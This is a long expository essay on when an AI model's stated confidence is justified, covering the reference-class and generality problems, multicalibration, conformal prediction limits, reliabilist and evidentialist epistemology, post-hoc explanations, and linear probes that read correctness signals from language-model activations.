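For the *Fight Club* question, 98 per cent seems a better estimate than 90 because it comes from a group of more similar questions. But the question also belongs to other groups, such as questions about the 1990s and questions with short answers. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between these groups the reference-class problem. It affects any use of statistics to estimate a single case, such as when an insurer estimates how likely a particular driver is to crash.

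The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but narrower classes have fewer members. The 50 per cent success rate on rare questions comes from only 100 answers, so it could be off by about 10 points either way. A researcher who wanted a separate figure for rare questions about silent films might have only five answers.

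A question can belong to two classes, neither of which is narrower than the other. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 film questions right (95 per cent), but only 140 of 200 questions that come late in a long conversation (70 per cent). If a user asks about *Fight Club* late in a long conversation, these totals don't settle how accurate she should expect the model to be. If only 20 of the tested questions belonged to both classes, the model could have got all 20 right or all 20 wrong with the same totals.

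Narrowing the class to a single question doesn't settle the matter either. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will give the same answer every time, so its success rate on that question is either 0 or 100 per cent. A confidence of 90 per cent therefore depends on more than the question and answer. It is the success rate of a class that someone has chosen, usually because they can't tell its members apart in any way that matters.

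### The generality problem

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a related difficulty in 1998 for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The process that produced her belief belongs to countless types, including seeing something, seeing something in good light, and classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. These types differ in reliability. Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had given no principled way to decide which type's reliability determines whether Smith's belief is justified, and they called this the generality problem.

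The reference-class problem is about which statistics to use to estimate a probability, whereas the generality problem is about what reliabilism itself implies. Even if a reliabilist knows how reliable every type of process is, she has not said whether Smith's belief is justified until she specifies which type is relevant.

A language model's answer raises the same difficulty. When Model B names Fincher with 90 per cent confidence, the process can be described as answering a question, as recalling a name that presumably appears in many of its training texts, or as running one particular network with one particular prompt. If the relevant type is "answering a question with 90 per cent confidence", a near-guess about a silent film is as well supported as the answer about *Fight Club*. If the type covers only this answer, the process is perfectly reliable whenever the answer is right, so every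 correct guess counts as justified.

Some philosophers reply that rival theories face the same problem. For example, an evidentialist who relies on the model's track record also has to decide which part of it is relevant to this answer. That reply may remove a reason to prefer evidentialism to reliabilism, but the user still has to choose between 98, 90 and 50.

### Multicalibration

One partial solution is to avoid choosing a single class and require the confidence figures to be right in many classes at once. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed this in 2018 under the name multicalibration. Given a collection of groups, which may overlap, a set of confidence figures is multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every stated value c,

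P(correct | stated confidence = c and the question is in S) ≈ c.

The approximation only has to hold where the group contains enough answers at that confidence value. Model B fails the test because the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 98 per cent of the time on common questions and 50 per cent of the time on rare ones.

A developer with an answer key can correct the figures in a series of steps:

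1. List the groups, for example rare questions, film questions and questions late in a conversation.
2. For each group and each level of confidence, compare the confidence with the success rate.
3. If the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance somewhere, shift the confidence of all the answers in that cell by the gap.
4. Repeat until no such gap remains.

Each shift lowers the Brier score by the cell's share of all answers times the square of the gap. For Model B, changing 90 to 50 for the 100 rare questions lowers it by 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016. Changing 90 to 98 for the 500 common ones lowers it by 0.5 × 0.08² = 0.0032, so the score falls from 0.15 to about 0.131 in total. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, the process must end after a limited number of corrections.

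Multicalibration partly solves the problem of the film question asked late in a conversation. With multicalibrated figures, answers at 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten both among film questions and among late questions, so the two groups no longer give different figures. But the success rate among late film questions could still differ unless the developer also listed that combination as a group.

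The user still depends on someone's choice of groups. The developer must be able to tell which group a question belongs to before anyone knows the right answer, and she needs enough marked answers from each group. If nobody thought to make a group for questions about films with misleading titles, the model could be badly overconfident on all of them and still pass the calibration test.

### No guarantee for each input

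Ideally, a confidence figure would be accurate for every possible input, with no need to list groups of inputs. Statistical results show that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data.

Much of this work concerns conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of possible answers instead of a confidence figure. A developer uses examples with known answers to decide how large the sets must be for, say, 90 per cent of them to contain the right answer. If new cases come from the same source as the examples, that rate holds on average, whatever the distribution of the data. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani in 2021, showed that when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input recurs, a method that guarantees the rate for each input separately under every distribution must return sets too large to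 be useful.

However many examples the developer has marked, some small region around the new input contains none of them. Her data would be the same whatever the right answers in that region were. To guarantee being right 90 per cent of the time there, whatever the truth, a method has to allow for nearly every possible answer.

Barber proved a similar result in 2020 for outcomes with two values, such as right and wrong. Suppose a model answers a long series of questions, none repeated, with 90 per cent confidence. In one possible world, each answer has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. In another, the model would always get a given question right or always get it wrong; nine-tenths of the questions are of the first kind, and nothing distinguishes the two kinds in advance. The marked answers look the same in both worlds, but the chance of success on the next question is 90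 per cent in the first and either 0 or 100 per cent in the second. An interval for that chance therefore can't be trustworthy in both worlds and also shrink to a narrow band around 90 per cent, even with unlimited data.

These theorems don't apply exactly to language models, because questions are strings of text and some of them recur. For a question as common as "Who directed *Fight Club*?", a developer could look up the right answer, and nobody would need the model's confidence. For questions that nobody has asked before, the theorems' setting is a reasonable approximation.

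The theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, but not good estimates under further assumptions. Multicalibration, for example, can give guarantees for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance. A developer can also assume that similar questions have similar success rates, and estimate the success rate for a new question from the marked answers to the questions most like it. She must then decide which similarities matter. *Fight Club* is similar both to other famous films and to other films adapted from novels, and Model B's success rate may differ between the two groups.

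## Whether a reliable record is enough to justify confidence

Suppose a film archive has tested a model on a large sample of its visitors' questions, and nine in ten of the answers the model gave with 90 per cent confidence were right. Nobody at the archive knows how the model arrives at its confidence figures. A visitor asks who directed *Fight Club*, and the model replies, "David Fincher, 90 per cent confident". Does the test justify that confidence, or does someone also need to know how the model arrived at it?

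### Reliabilism

Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, even if nobody understands that process. In the best-known version, process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if the process tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees that a door is closed is justified in believing it because vision is usually accurate, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

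Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people who rely on machine learning implicitly assume that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They borrow an example in which an expert birdwatcher and a novice both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing. The expert couldn't describe the mental processes behind her identification, but they are reliable, so only her belief is justified. On this view, a well-trained bird classifier's identifications are justified for the same reason.

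Reliability is not quite the same as a good record. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's comparison of reliable processes to espresso machines. An unreliable machine may make a good cup by luck, but only a reliable one is likely to make another tomorrow. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) likewise treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. The archive's test is evidence that its model has this propensity.

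### From beliefs to degrees of confidence

Goldman's definition counts true and false beliefs, but 90 per cent confidence in Fincher is neither true nor false. At least three philosophers have extended reliabilism to cover degrees of confidence.

- Jeff Dunn proposed in 2015 that a process is reliable, for degrees of confidence, to the extent that it is calibrated.
- Weng Hong Tang proposed in 2016 that confidence must rest on a ground, such as an apparent memory. Confidence of 90 per cent is justified if the objective probability of the claim, given that ground, is about 90 per cent.
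- Richard Pettigrew argued in 2021 that neither account explains why anyone should want justified confidence. He proposed that confidence is justified if its expected accuracy, given its ground, is as high as possible.

Pettigrew also argued that the three accounts, properly understood, agree about which degrees of confidence are justified. This is plausible if we measure accuracy by a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, because the degree of confidence with the best expected score is then the claim's actual probability given the ground.

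On these reliabilist accounts, anyone with an answer key can get direct evidence about justification by running a calibration test. But the standard is easy to meet. Model A's constant 70 per cent is justified if it is based only on the fact that the model is answering a trivia question, even though it doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. A reliabilist can accept this, since a forecaster who knows only the local climate may also be justified in giving a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, even though her forecasts aren't very useful.

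### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which carry out too many steps for anyone to check. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing the results of a reliable algorithm even if she can't follow how it produced them. Durán has since extended the view to machine learning.

The theory departs from Goldman's in one important way. For Goldman, a process only has to be reliable, and nobody needs a reason to think that it is. Durán and Formanek do require such reasons, because otherwise the theory couldn't explain why scientists bother to test their simulations. Durán sorts the reasons into three types of reliability indicator:

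- **Technical performance.** This includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on unfamiliar inputs. A calibration test belongs here.
- **Computer-based scientific practice.** This concerns whether the algorithm incorporates expert knowledge and accepted theories.
- **Social construction of reliability.** This covers debate, replication and the other ways in which a community comes to accept or reject an algorithm's results.

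His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It drew on a graph of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs, which is an indicator of the second type. Other scientists then warned that the drug might harm patients with weak immune systems, and that debate helped establish when to rely on the suggestion.

The second type is hard to apply to a language model's expressed confidence. Developers don't usually build a theory of film history into a model, let alone a theory of how sure it should be about directors. The archive has its test and perhaps other people's audits, so it relies mostly on the first type and partly on the third.

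Durán thinks that technical performance alone is not enough to justify confidence, and gives a face classifier as an example. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate people convicted or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that, however accurate the network was, Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of their face, since the network's categories had no connection with any established knowledge about crime.

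The verdict seems right, but one can reach it without the other two types of indicator. Durán takes the score to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time. But AUROC doesn't measure how often a positive result is correct, which depends on who is being classified. About 39 per cent of the people in the photographs were in the criminal group. If the network labelled 90 per cent of each group correctly, about 85 per cent of the people it flagged in the test would be in the criminal group. In a population where 1 per cent of people belong to that group, the figure would be about 8 per cent. The two groups' photographs may also have differed in ways unrelated to the faces. A plain reliabilist can therefore say that the network was never shown to be reliable on the public.

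If it had been, a reliabilist could hardly deny that someone it flagged probably had a conviction, but that would not settle whether the police should act on the flag.

### The case against requiring transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explaining a model's workings instead of testing it only moves the problem of justification to the explanation. Let A be an opaque algorithm that classifies skin cancers, and let P be a second algorithm that explains A's results in terms of the size, shape and colour of moles. A doctor who sees P's output still needs a reason to believe that it describes A correctly, since P may have ignored the variables that mattered. To trust P she would need to understand it, which may require a third algorithm.

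This is a good reason to test explanations but a weak reason to reject them, because the same regress threatens reliability. The archive relied on an answer key, the key's compilers relied on reference books, and so on. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they can't say where such a chain ends. In practice people stop when they run out of serious doubts, and a doctor could do the same with P. If P attributes a diagnosis to a mole's colour, for example, someone can alter the colour in the image and see whether A's diagnosis changes.

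Durán's second, stronger argument is that the functions that produced an output can't on their own justify believing it, because that would be circular. The digital thermometer's circuit diagram had the same limitation.

Neither argument shows that transparency is worthless. Durán and Jongsma count it among the things that can support a claim of reliability. At one point they even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

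### The demand for reasons

Many philosophers think that a justified belief must make sense from the believer's point of view, so reliability alone is not enough. Access internalists hold that the believer must be able to identify her reasons by reflection. Evidentialists such as Conee and Feldman hold that her confidence must fit her evidence.

These views require access to reasons, which is different from access to how a process works. Someone who remembers seeing Fincher's name on a poster has a reason to believe that he directed the film, even though she doesn't know how her memory stores names. Durán calls transparency an "internalist" approach because it looks for justification inside the algorithm. But what is inside an algorithm is usually well outside the user's point of view, so an access internalist need not look for justification there.

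Laurence BonJour published the best-known case against reliabilism in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought the belief was irrational because, from Norman's point of view, it could only be true by accident.

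The corresponding model would answer questions about films with complete confidence and never be wrong. It can't cite a source, and nobody has checked its answers. A visitor finds it on an anonymous website, asks who directed an obscure silent film, and believes the answer. Her belief is justified according to the simplest form of process reliabilism, but most people would probably say she is being gullible.

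Keith Lehrer described a similar case in 1990. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer and computer in the head of a man called Truetemp, and the device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He accepts them without ever checking them or wondering where they come from. Lehrer thought that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, even when he correctly thinks so.

Suppose an engineer has secretly connected the model's confidence figures to a carefully checked film database. The figures are now highly reliable, and unlike Norman's hunches, they are reliable by design. But the visitor doesn't know about the connection, and the model doesn't mention the database if she asks why it is so sure. If Lehrer is right about Truetemp, good engineering that she knows nothing about doesn't give her knowledge.

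Reliabilists can reply that the visitor's belief isn't justified. Besides reliability, Goldman's 1979 paper already required that the person have no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. The visitor had one, since she could have reflected that anonymous websites are often wrong. Computational reliabilism supports the same conclusion more directly, because she has no reason to think the model reliable.

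Another reply is that intuitions about such cases are poor evidence. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg found that people were more willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature if they had just read a clear case of someone lacking knowledge, and less willing after a clear case of someone having it.

Both cases, though, depend on ignorance of the record. Suppose Norman had written down his last 1,000 hunches and found them all correct. He still couldn't explain his power, but he would have an excellent reason to trust it. The archive likewise has a record in its test results. An evidentialist should accept them as evidence, just as she accepts a thermometer's record without asking to see the circuit diagram. She and the reliabilist can agree, for different reasons, that the archive is entitled to rely on the 90.

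Evidentialists and reliabilists are more likely to disagree about a visitor who has further evidence. If a respected film guide lists a different director, an evidentialist will say that her confidence should reflect both the guide and the model's record, and so should probably fall below 90 per cent. A reliabilist can reach the same answer, but only by counting "weighing the model against the guide" as a process available to her. Specifying that process raises the generality problem again.

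### The model's confidence and the user's reliance

These cases raise the question of whether the model's 90 is justified, and the separate question of whether the visitor is justified in relying on it.

The first question may not make sense if taken literally. A thermometer can be accurate without having any beliefs to justify, and Schmidt and Blatt (2026) doubt that present language models have beliefs in the full sense (*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*). If a model does have something like beliefs, reliabilists would judge its confidence by its calibration, and evidentialists by the evidence it has from its prompt and training. Those who deny that it has beliefs can still ask whether 90 is a well-supported figure.

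The second question is about a person, whose beliefs can be justified. Grindrod argues in *Computational Beliefs* that the beliefs people form from an algorithm's output can be justified and true. But the process that produces such a belief includes whatever the person does with the output. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude beyond reasonable doubt that the object is a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The same reading can therefore be part of an unreliable process in one person and a reliable process in another.

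Model B from the trivia example shows how much this can matter. A user who believes all 1,000 of its answers will have 700 true beliefs. If the user instead accepts only the 600 answers given with 90 per cent confidence, of which 540 are right, and looks up the other 400, correcting any that are wrong, the total rises to 940.

Whether a model's figures are right is a separate question from whether a user is justified in relying on the model. The anonymous website's figures are excellent, but a visitor has no good reason to rely on them. Model C is overconfident, so its figures are wrong, yet a user who has seen its test results can read its 99s as 90s and be justified in her own confidence.

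Most users can't run such tests. Schmidt and Blatt therefore argue that users need independent certifiers, who would assess both how often the outputs are right and how well people interpret them. They also think certifiers need a "construction model", a document listing the system's main components, the design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. If they are right, computational reliabilism lets users do without transparency only because certifiers have some.

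A certificate can also go out of date. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that an updated medical system may diagnose a patient differently from an earlier patient with the same symptoms and history. Users learn by experience when to trust a system, and updates can make that experience misleading. If the archive's supplier replaces the model, the record describes a model the archive no longer uses, even if the new one has the same name.

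Even without an update, one error may be a reason to reconsider. Paul Humphreys has argued that a single egregious mistake can undermine a claim of reliability while hardly changing the success rate. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that such errors occur when some indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

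Expressed confidence is open to the same kind of surprise. Even a well-calibrated model will make some ordinary mistakes at 90 per cent confidence, so one of them is no cause for alarm. But a model that worked as assumed would almost never say, with 90 per cent confidence, that Napoleon directed *Fight Club*. If the model does say this, its past record may be a poor guide to what it is doing now.

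### Explanations after the fact

Someone who wants more than a reliable record can ask for an explanation. Explanations produced after a decision are common in machine learning, but Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that they generally don't reveal how the original model works.

Their main target is LIME, a method that approximates a complex model with a simple linear one near a single case. If a bank's model rejects Steve's loan application, LIME fits a linear model that also rejects it, then reports how much weight that model gives to his income and debts. Stacey's application would yield different weights, because a straight line can follow a curve only near one point. Suppose a score is the square of income in some unit. The slope is 2 at an income of 1 and 6 at an income of 3. The line fitted at 1 predicts a score of 5 at an income of 3, where the real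 score is 9.

Babic illustrated the point in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*. In the example, a judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the clerk explains that the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. That explanation may fit the judge's decisions without being the reason she made them.

The objection is somewhat too broad. If Steve only wants to know whether slightly more income would have got him the loan, he can find out from a line that is accurate near his case. But he can't use it to judge whether the refusal was sound, since LIME would explain a mistaken refusal in the same way.

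Language models usually explain themselves differently, by writing more text. The visitor may read that Fincher is known for dark thrillers and that *Fight Club* is typical of his work. This explanation is another output, and she would need separate evidence before treating it as a report of what produced the 90.

Such explanations nevertheless affect how much people trust a model's answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely language models' answers were to be right. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found something similar when people worked with an AI system on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews.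 Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint performance of person and system.

But Steyvers and colleagues also found that when they altered the explanations so that the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. So explanations can help users if they carry information about correctness. The altered wording worked because the internal confidence was already a fairly good guide to which answers were right, and the researchers needed an answer key to establish that.

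An explanation can also justify an answer by giving reasons that the user can check. Babic and colleagues compare this with an appeal court, which considers whether a trial judge's stated reasons support her ruling, not whether those reasons actually moved her. Similarly, a valid proof is a good reason to believe a theorem even if the model that wrote the proof found the theorem another way. If a model tells the visitor that Fincher's name is in the opening credits, she can watch them and base her belief on what she sees instead of on the model's stated confidence of 90.

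### When people are owed reasons

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output. Their title refers instead to justifying the model's deployment. They argue that when a model's use has moral consequences, reliability doesn't justify deploying it, and developers need to surround its outputs with a moral "wrapper" of robust human processes.

Babic and colleagues make a similar distinction using the waiting list for kidneys. Suppose an algorithm weighs all the appropriate medical factors but also reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. The algorithm is unfair even though everyone can see how it works. They argue that a patient is owed a morally acceptable reason for his place on the list, such as his need or his chance of surviving the operation, and that a description of the algorithm's internal workings would not provide one.

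A probability estimate can be justified without settling what anyone should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Suppose it is well calibrated and gives one baby a risk of 30 per cent. A doctor who thinks that missing an infection is nineteen times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly should treat any baby whose risk is above 5 per cent, while one who thinks the two errors equally bad should treat only above 50 per cent. Both can accept the estimate, but the first should treat this baby and the second should wait.

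Schmidt and Blatt suggest that higher stakes also raise the standard for calling a process reliable, so a success rate good enough for a film quiz may not be good enough for a bomb-disposal robot. This makes sense for a process that only reports "door" or "no door". When a system reports a probability, there is less need to make justification depend on the stakes. Both doctors can consider the 30 per cent estimate equally well supported, and the parents can still ask why their baby was or wasn't treated.

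## Signals of correctness inside the model

The film archive's test shows how often the model's answers at 90 per cent confidence are right, but it gives one figure for both famous and obscure films. The model computes thousands of numbers before it writes a word, and some of them may differ between questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. If so, the archive could use them to make a second estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, and compare it with the stated 90 per cent.

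### How to build a probe for correctness

The usual tool is a probe. To build one for film questions, a researcher would:

1. Put a few thousand questions to the model and save its activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the question. In Qwen2.5 7B, this gives a list *h* of 3,584 numbers for each question.
2. Mark each of the model's answers as right (1) or wrong (0), using an answer key.
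3. Find a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that w·h + b predicts the marks as closely as possible. (The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.) A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from memorising the examples.
4. Test the probe on questions it was not fitted to. This step is essential, because with 3,584 weights a probe can fit almost any marks on a small set of examples.

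The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score depends on how far along that direction a question lies.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found such a direction for true and false statements without labels. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". In a 2025 paper, Hadas Orgad and colleagues predicted errors in answers the models had written themselves. They found the strongest signal at the tokens containing the answer, which would be "David Fincher" in the archive's case.

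### Two directions in one network

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares the signal for correctness with the signal for stated confidence in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). It uses four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions.

In one study, researchers had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers. The prompt didn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5 7B, a question's position along the probe's direction correlated with that share at 0.80. On new questions, the best probe explained 55 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

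The researchers took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Like the P(IK) method, the probe therefore estimates how likely the model is to get a question right. For the *Fight Club* question, it gives the archive the same estimate whether the model then names Fincher or Tarantino.

A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when a prompt asked only for a rating. It explained up to 85 per cent of the variation. Miao and Ungar then compared the two lists of weights, *w* and *v*, by their cosine similarity,

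cos(w, v) = w·v / (|w| |v|),

which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has the information it needs for well-calibrated confidence but fails to use it when it writes the figure.

### Whether perpendicular means independent

Suppose a room contains two temperature sensors. One display shows only the first sensor's reading, so its weights on the two readings are (1, 0). Another display shows only the second sensor's reading, so its weights are (0, 1). The two sets of weights are perpendicular, but the displays rise and fall together because both sensors are in the same room.

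The covariance of two probes' outputs depends on how the activations vary as well as on the probes' weights. If the weight vectors are w and v and the activations have covariance matrix Σ, the outputs have covariance wᵀΣv, whereas the cosine between the weight vectors is wᵀv divided by the product of their lengths. Either can be zero when the other is not. Nearly perpendicular weights are also unremarkable in a space this large, because two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√3584, or ±0.017.

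The cosine also depends on how one defines the directions. Instead of fitting a probe, a researcher can subtract the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and do the same for accuracy. With this method, Miao and Ungar found a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence.

Their appendix contains better tests of independence. They found ten directions that predicted stated confidence, removed them from the activations and refitted the correctness probe. The probe kept 72 to 96 per cent of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. When they instead removed ten directions that predicted correctness, the confidence probe kept 96 to 99 per cent of its explanatory power. This suggests that the network stores most of the two signals separately, at least in a form that linear probes can read.

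But the signals were not entirely independent. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets of directions reached 0.40 at one layer. Kim and Kang's results also count against complete independence, since the confidence their similarly sized models expressed separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

### When the model rates and solves together

When a single prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem, the relation between the directions reversed, with the cosine between the average-difference directions falling as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the network treats effort on a hard problem as a sign of confidence.

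That explanation is doubtful, because their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either, so written reasoning didn't cause the reversal. The request to solve the problem may have changed the activations in some other way. A test with the rating after the solution would help settle this.

### Making the stated figure follow the probe

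Miao and Ungar used both signals to correct the models' stated confidence. To find the steering direction, they asked for confidence using eleven versions of a prompt, most of which urged some degree of caution or confidence. They took the direction to be the average difference in activations between high and low ratings of the same question. Adding it raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

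To correct the model's stated confidence, the probe first estimates the model's chance of solving a problem, and a curve fitted to marked validation problems adjusts the estimate. The software then chooses the steering strength at which the model's average stated confidence matches the adjusted estimate. For example, Qwen stated an average confidence of 66 per cent on mathematics problems without steering and 29 per cent at a strength of −0.75. If the adjusted estimate for a problem is 29 per cent, the software steers at a strength of about −0.75. The model solves the problem in a separate run, without steering.

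The table gives the results on MATH, the only dataset with reported results for the full correction. All figures are in percentage points, and the average gap is the difference between confidence and accuracy on each question, averaged over questions.

| Model | Calibration error before | After | Average gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
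| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

The probe probably accounts for most of these large improvements. Steering is designed to make the model's stated confidence roughly match the probe's estimate, so a developer could skip the steering and display that estimate directly. Miao and Ungar don't report how well that would work.

The comparison also favours the probe method, because the probe and its adjustment used marked answers and the original stated confidence did not. Marked answers can be used to correct the confidence of an overconfident model like Model C without any access to its activations. A fairer test would adjust the models' stated confidence on the same validation problems and then measure how much the probe adds.

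### The two answer keys again

A model's activations, like its outputs, depend on its weights and its input. In the example of the ten film questions, the activations would be the same under either of the two opposite answer keys, so we couldn't use even a complete record of them to determine which key is the real one. Activations therefore can't show that the model's confidence is warranted, for the same reason that dependence results can't.

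A probe's connection to the truth comes from the researcher's marks. If she reversed every mark and refitted the probe, its weights would be −w and its constant 1 − b, so it would give 0.1 wherever the original gave 0.9. The new probe would do just as well on a held-out test if she also reversed the marks there.

A probe trained on randomly assigned correctness labels would do no better than chance on new questions. If a probe trained on the real labels does better, the activations must contain something that correlates with being right, even though identifying it requires an answer key.

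Burns and colleagues' method may look like a counterexample, since it uses no labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and its negation, and looks for a probe whose scores p⁺ and p⁻ minimise

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. The total is 0.01 whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, so the method can sort statements into two groups but can't tell which group is true.

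One reliably marked statement could settle that. It is harder to tell whether the probe has found truth or some other property that a statement and its negation can't share. Being believed by most people is nearly such a property, and a probe that tracked it would give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a high score. To rule that out, the researcher needs marked statements that most people get wrong.

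### What a second signal adds

A trained and tested probe can score a new question before anyone knows the answer. This could help with Model B, whose answers at 90 per cent confidence were nearly always right on common questions but right only half the time on rare ones. In the best case, the probe would score common questions high and rare ones low. A user who saw 90 per cent confidence with a low score would then expect the answer to be right only about half the time.

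The developer has learned that the 90 is too high without checking that particular answer. She also didn't have to think of "rare questions" as a group, because she could sort answers by the probe's score. Running a probe takes little extra compute because it uses numbers the network already computes, whereas measuring agreement between samples may require generating ten or twenty extra answers.

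But a probe's score needs its own calibration test. In Xia and colleagues' comparison on SciQ, the probe that best separated right answers from wrong ones was poorly calibrated. The user would need to know how often low-scoring answers to questions like hers are right, which raises the reference-class problem again.

### Probes on unfamiliar material

A probe trained on some subjects often works on another. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with LLaMA 30B. They trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, leaving out one subject each time and testing the probes on it. The probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of the statements correctly. Accuracy was highest for capital cities, which overlapped with a training set about cities.

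They then tested the probes on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy, in per cent, across three layers. For the extra training, they added the original, positive versions of the test statements and some negated statements about the other subject.

| Test statements | Originals | Negations | Negations after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
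| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

About half of the negations were true, and random guessing would have got about 50 per cent right. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. The probes may partly detect whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without a "doesn't". This can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that ignored the negation completely would have got only about 18 per cent of the negated scientific facts right.

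In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported that models represent truth along two directions, one that works for both positive and negated statements and another that reverses under negation. A probe trained only on positive statements can't separate the two directions, so training on both kinds of statements should help.

Error detectors can also fail on other kinds of material. Orgad and colleagues found that theirs transferred between tasks that needed similar skills but not to tasks in general. Miao and Ungar showed that a steering direction taken from mathematics problems could raise and lower confidence on three other datasets. But that direction is for stated confidence, so the result doesn't show that a correctness probe trained on mathematics would work on film questions.

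*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing probes rest on three flawed assumptions. It proposes a probe with more than two categories, combined with conformal prediction. Unfamiliar material remains a problem because conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't extend to cases from a new source.

### Information the model does not use

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen2.5 7B's written replies flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45 per cent. A probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

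The researchers describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. But they get that number by subtracting the share of hazards flagged from the AUROC, which is a different kind of measure. The probe classified 96 per cent of cases correctly and the model's replies 70 per cent, a gap of 26 points. The keyword search that scored the replies also missed phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search found that the model had flagged 73 per cent of the hazards.

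The probe's success may also be partly due to how the cases were assembled. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished the two sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the network has done little processing, so the wording of a case probably reveals a good deal about which group it belongs to.

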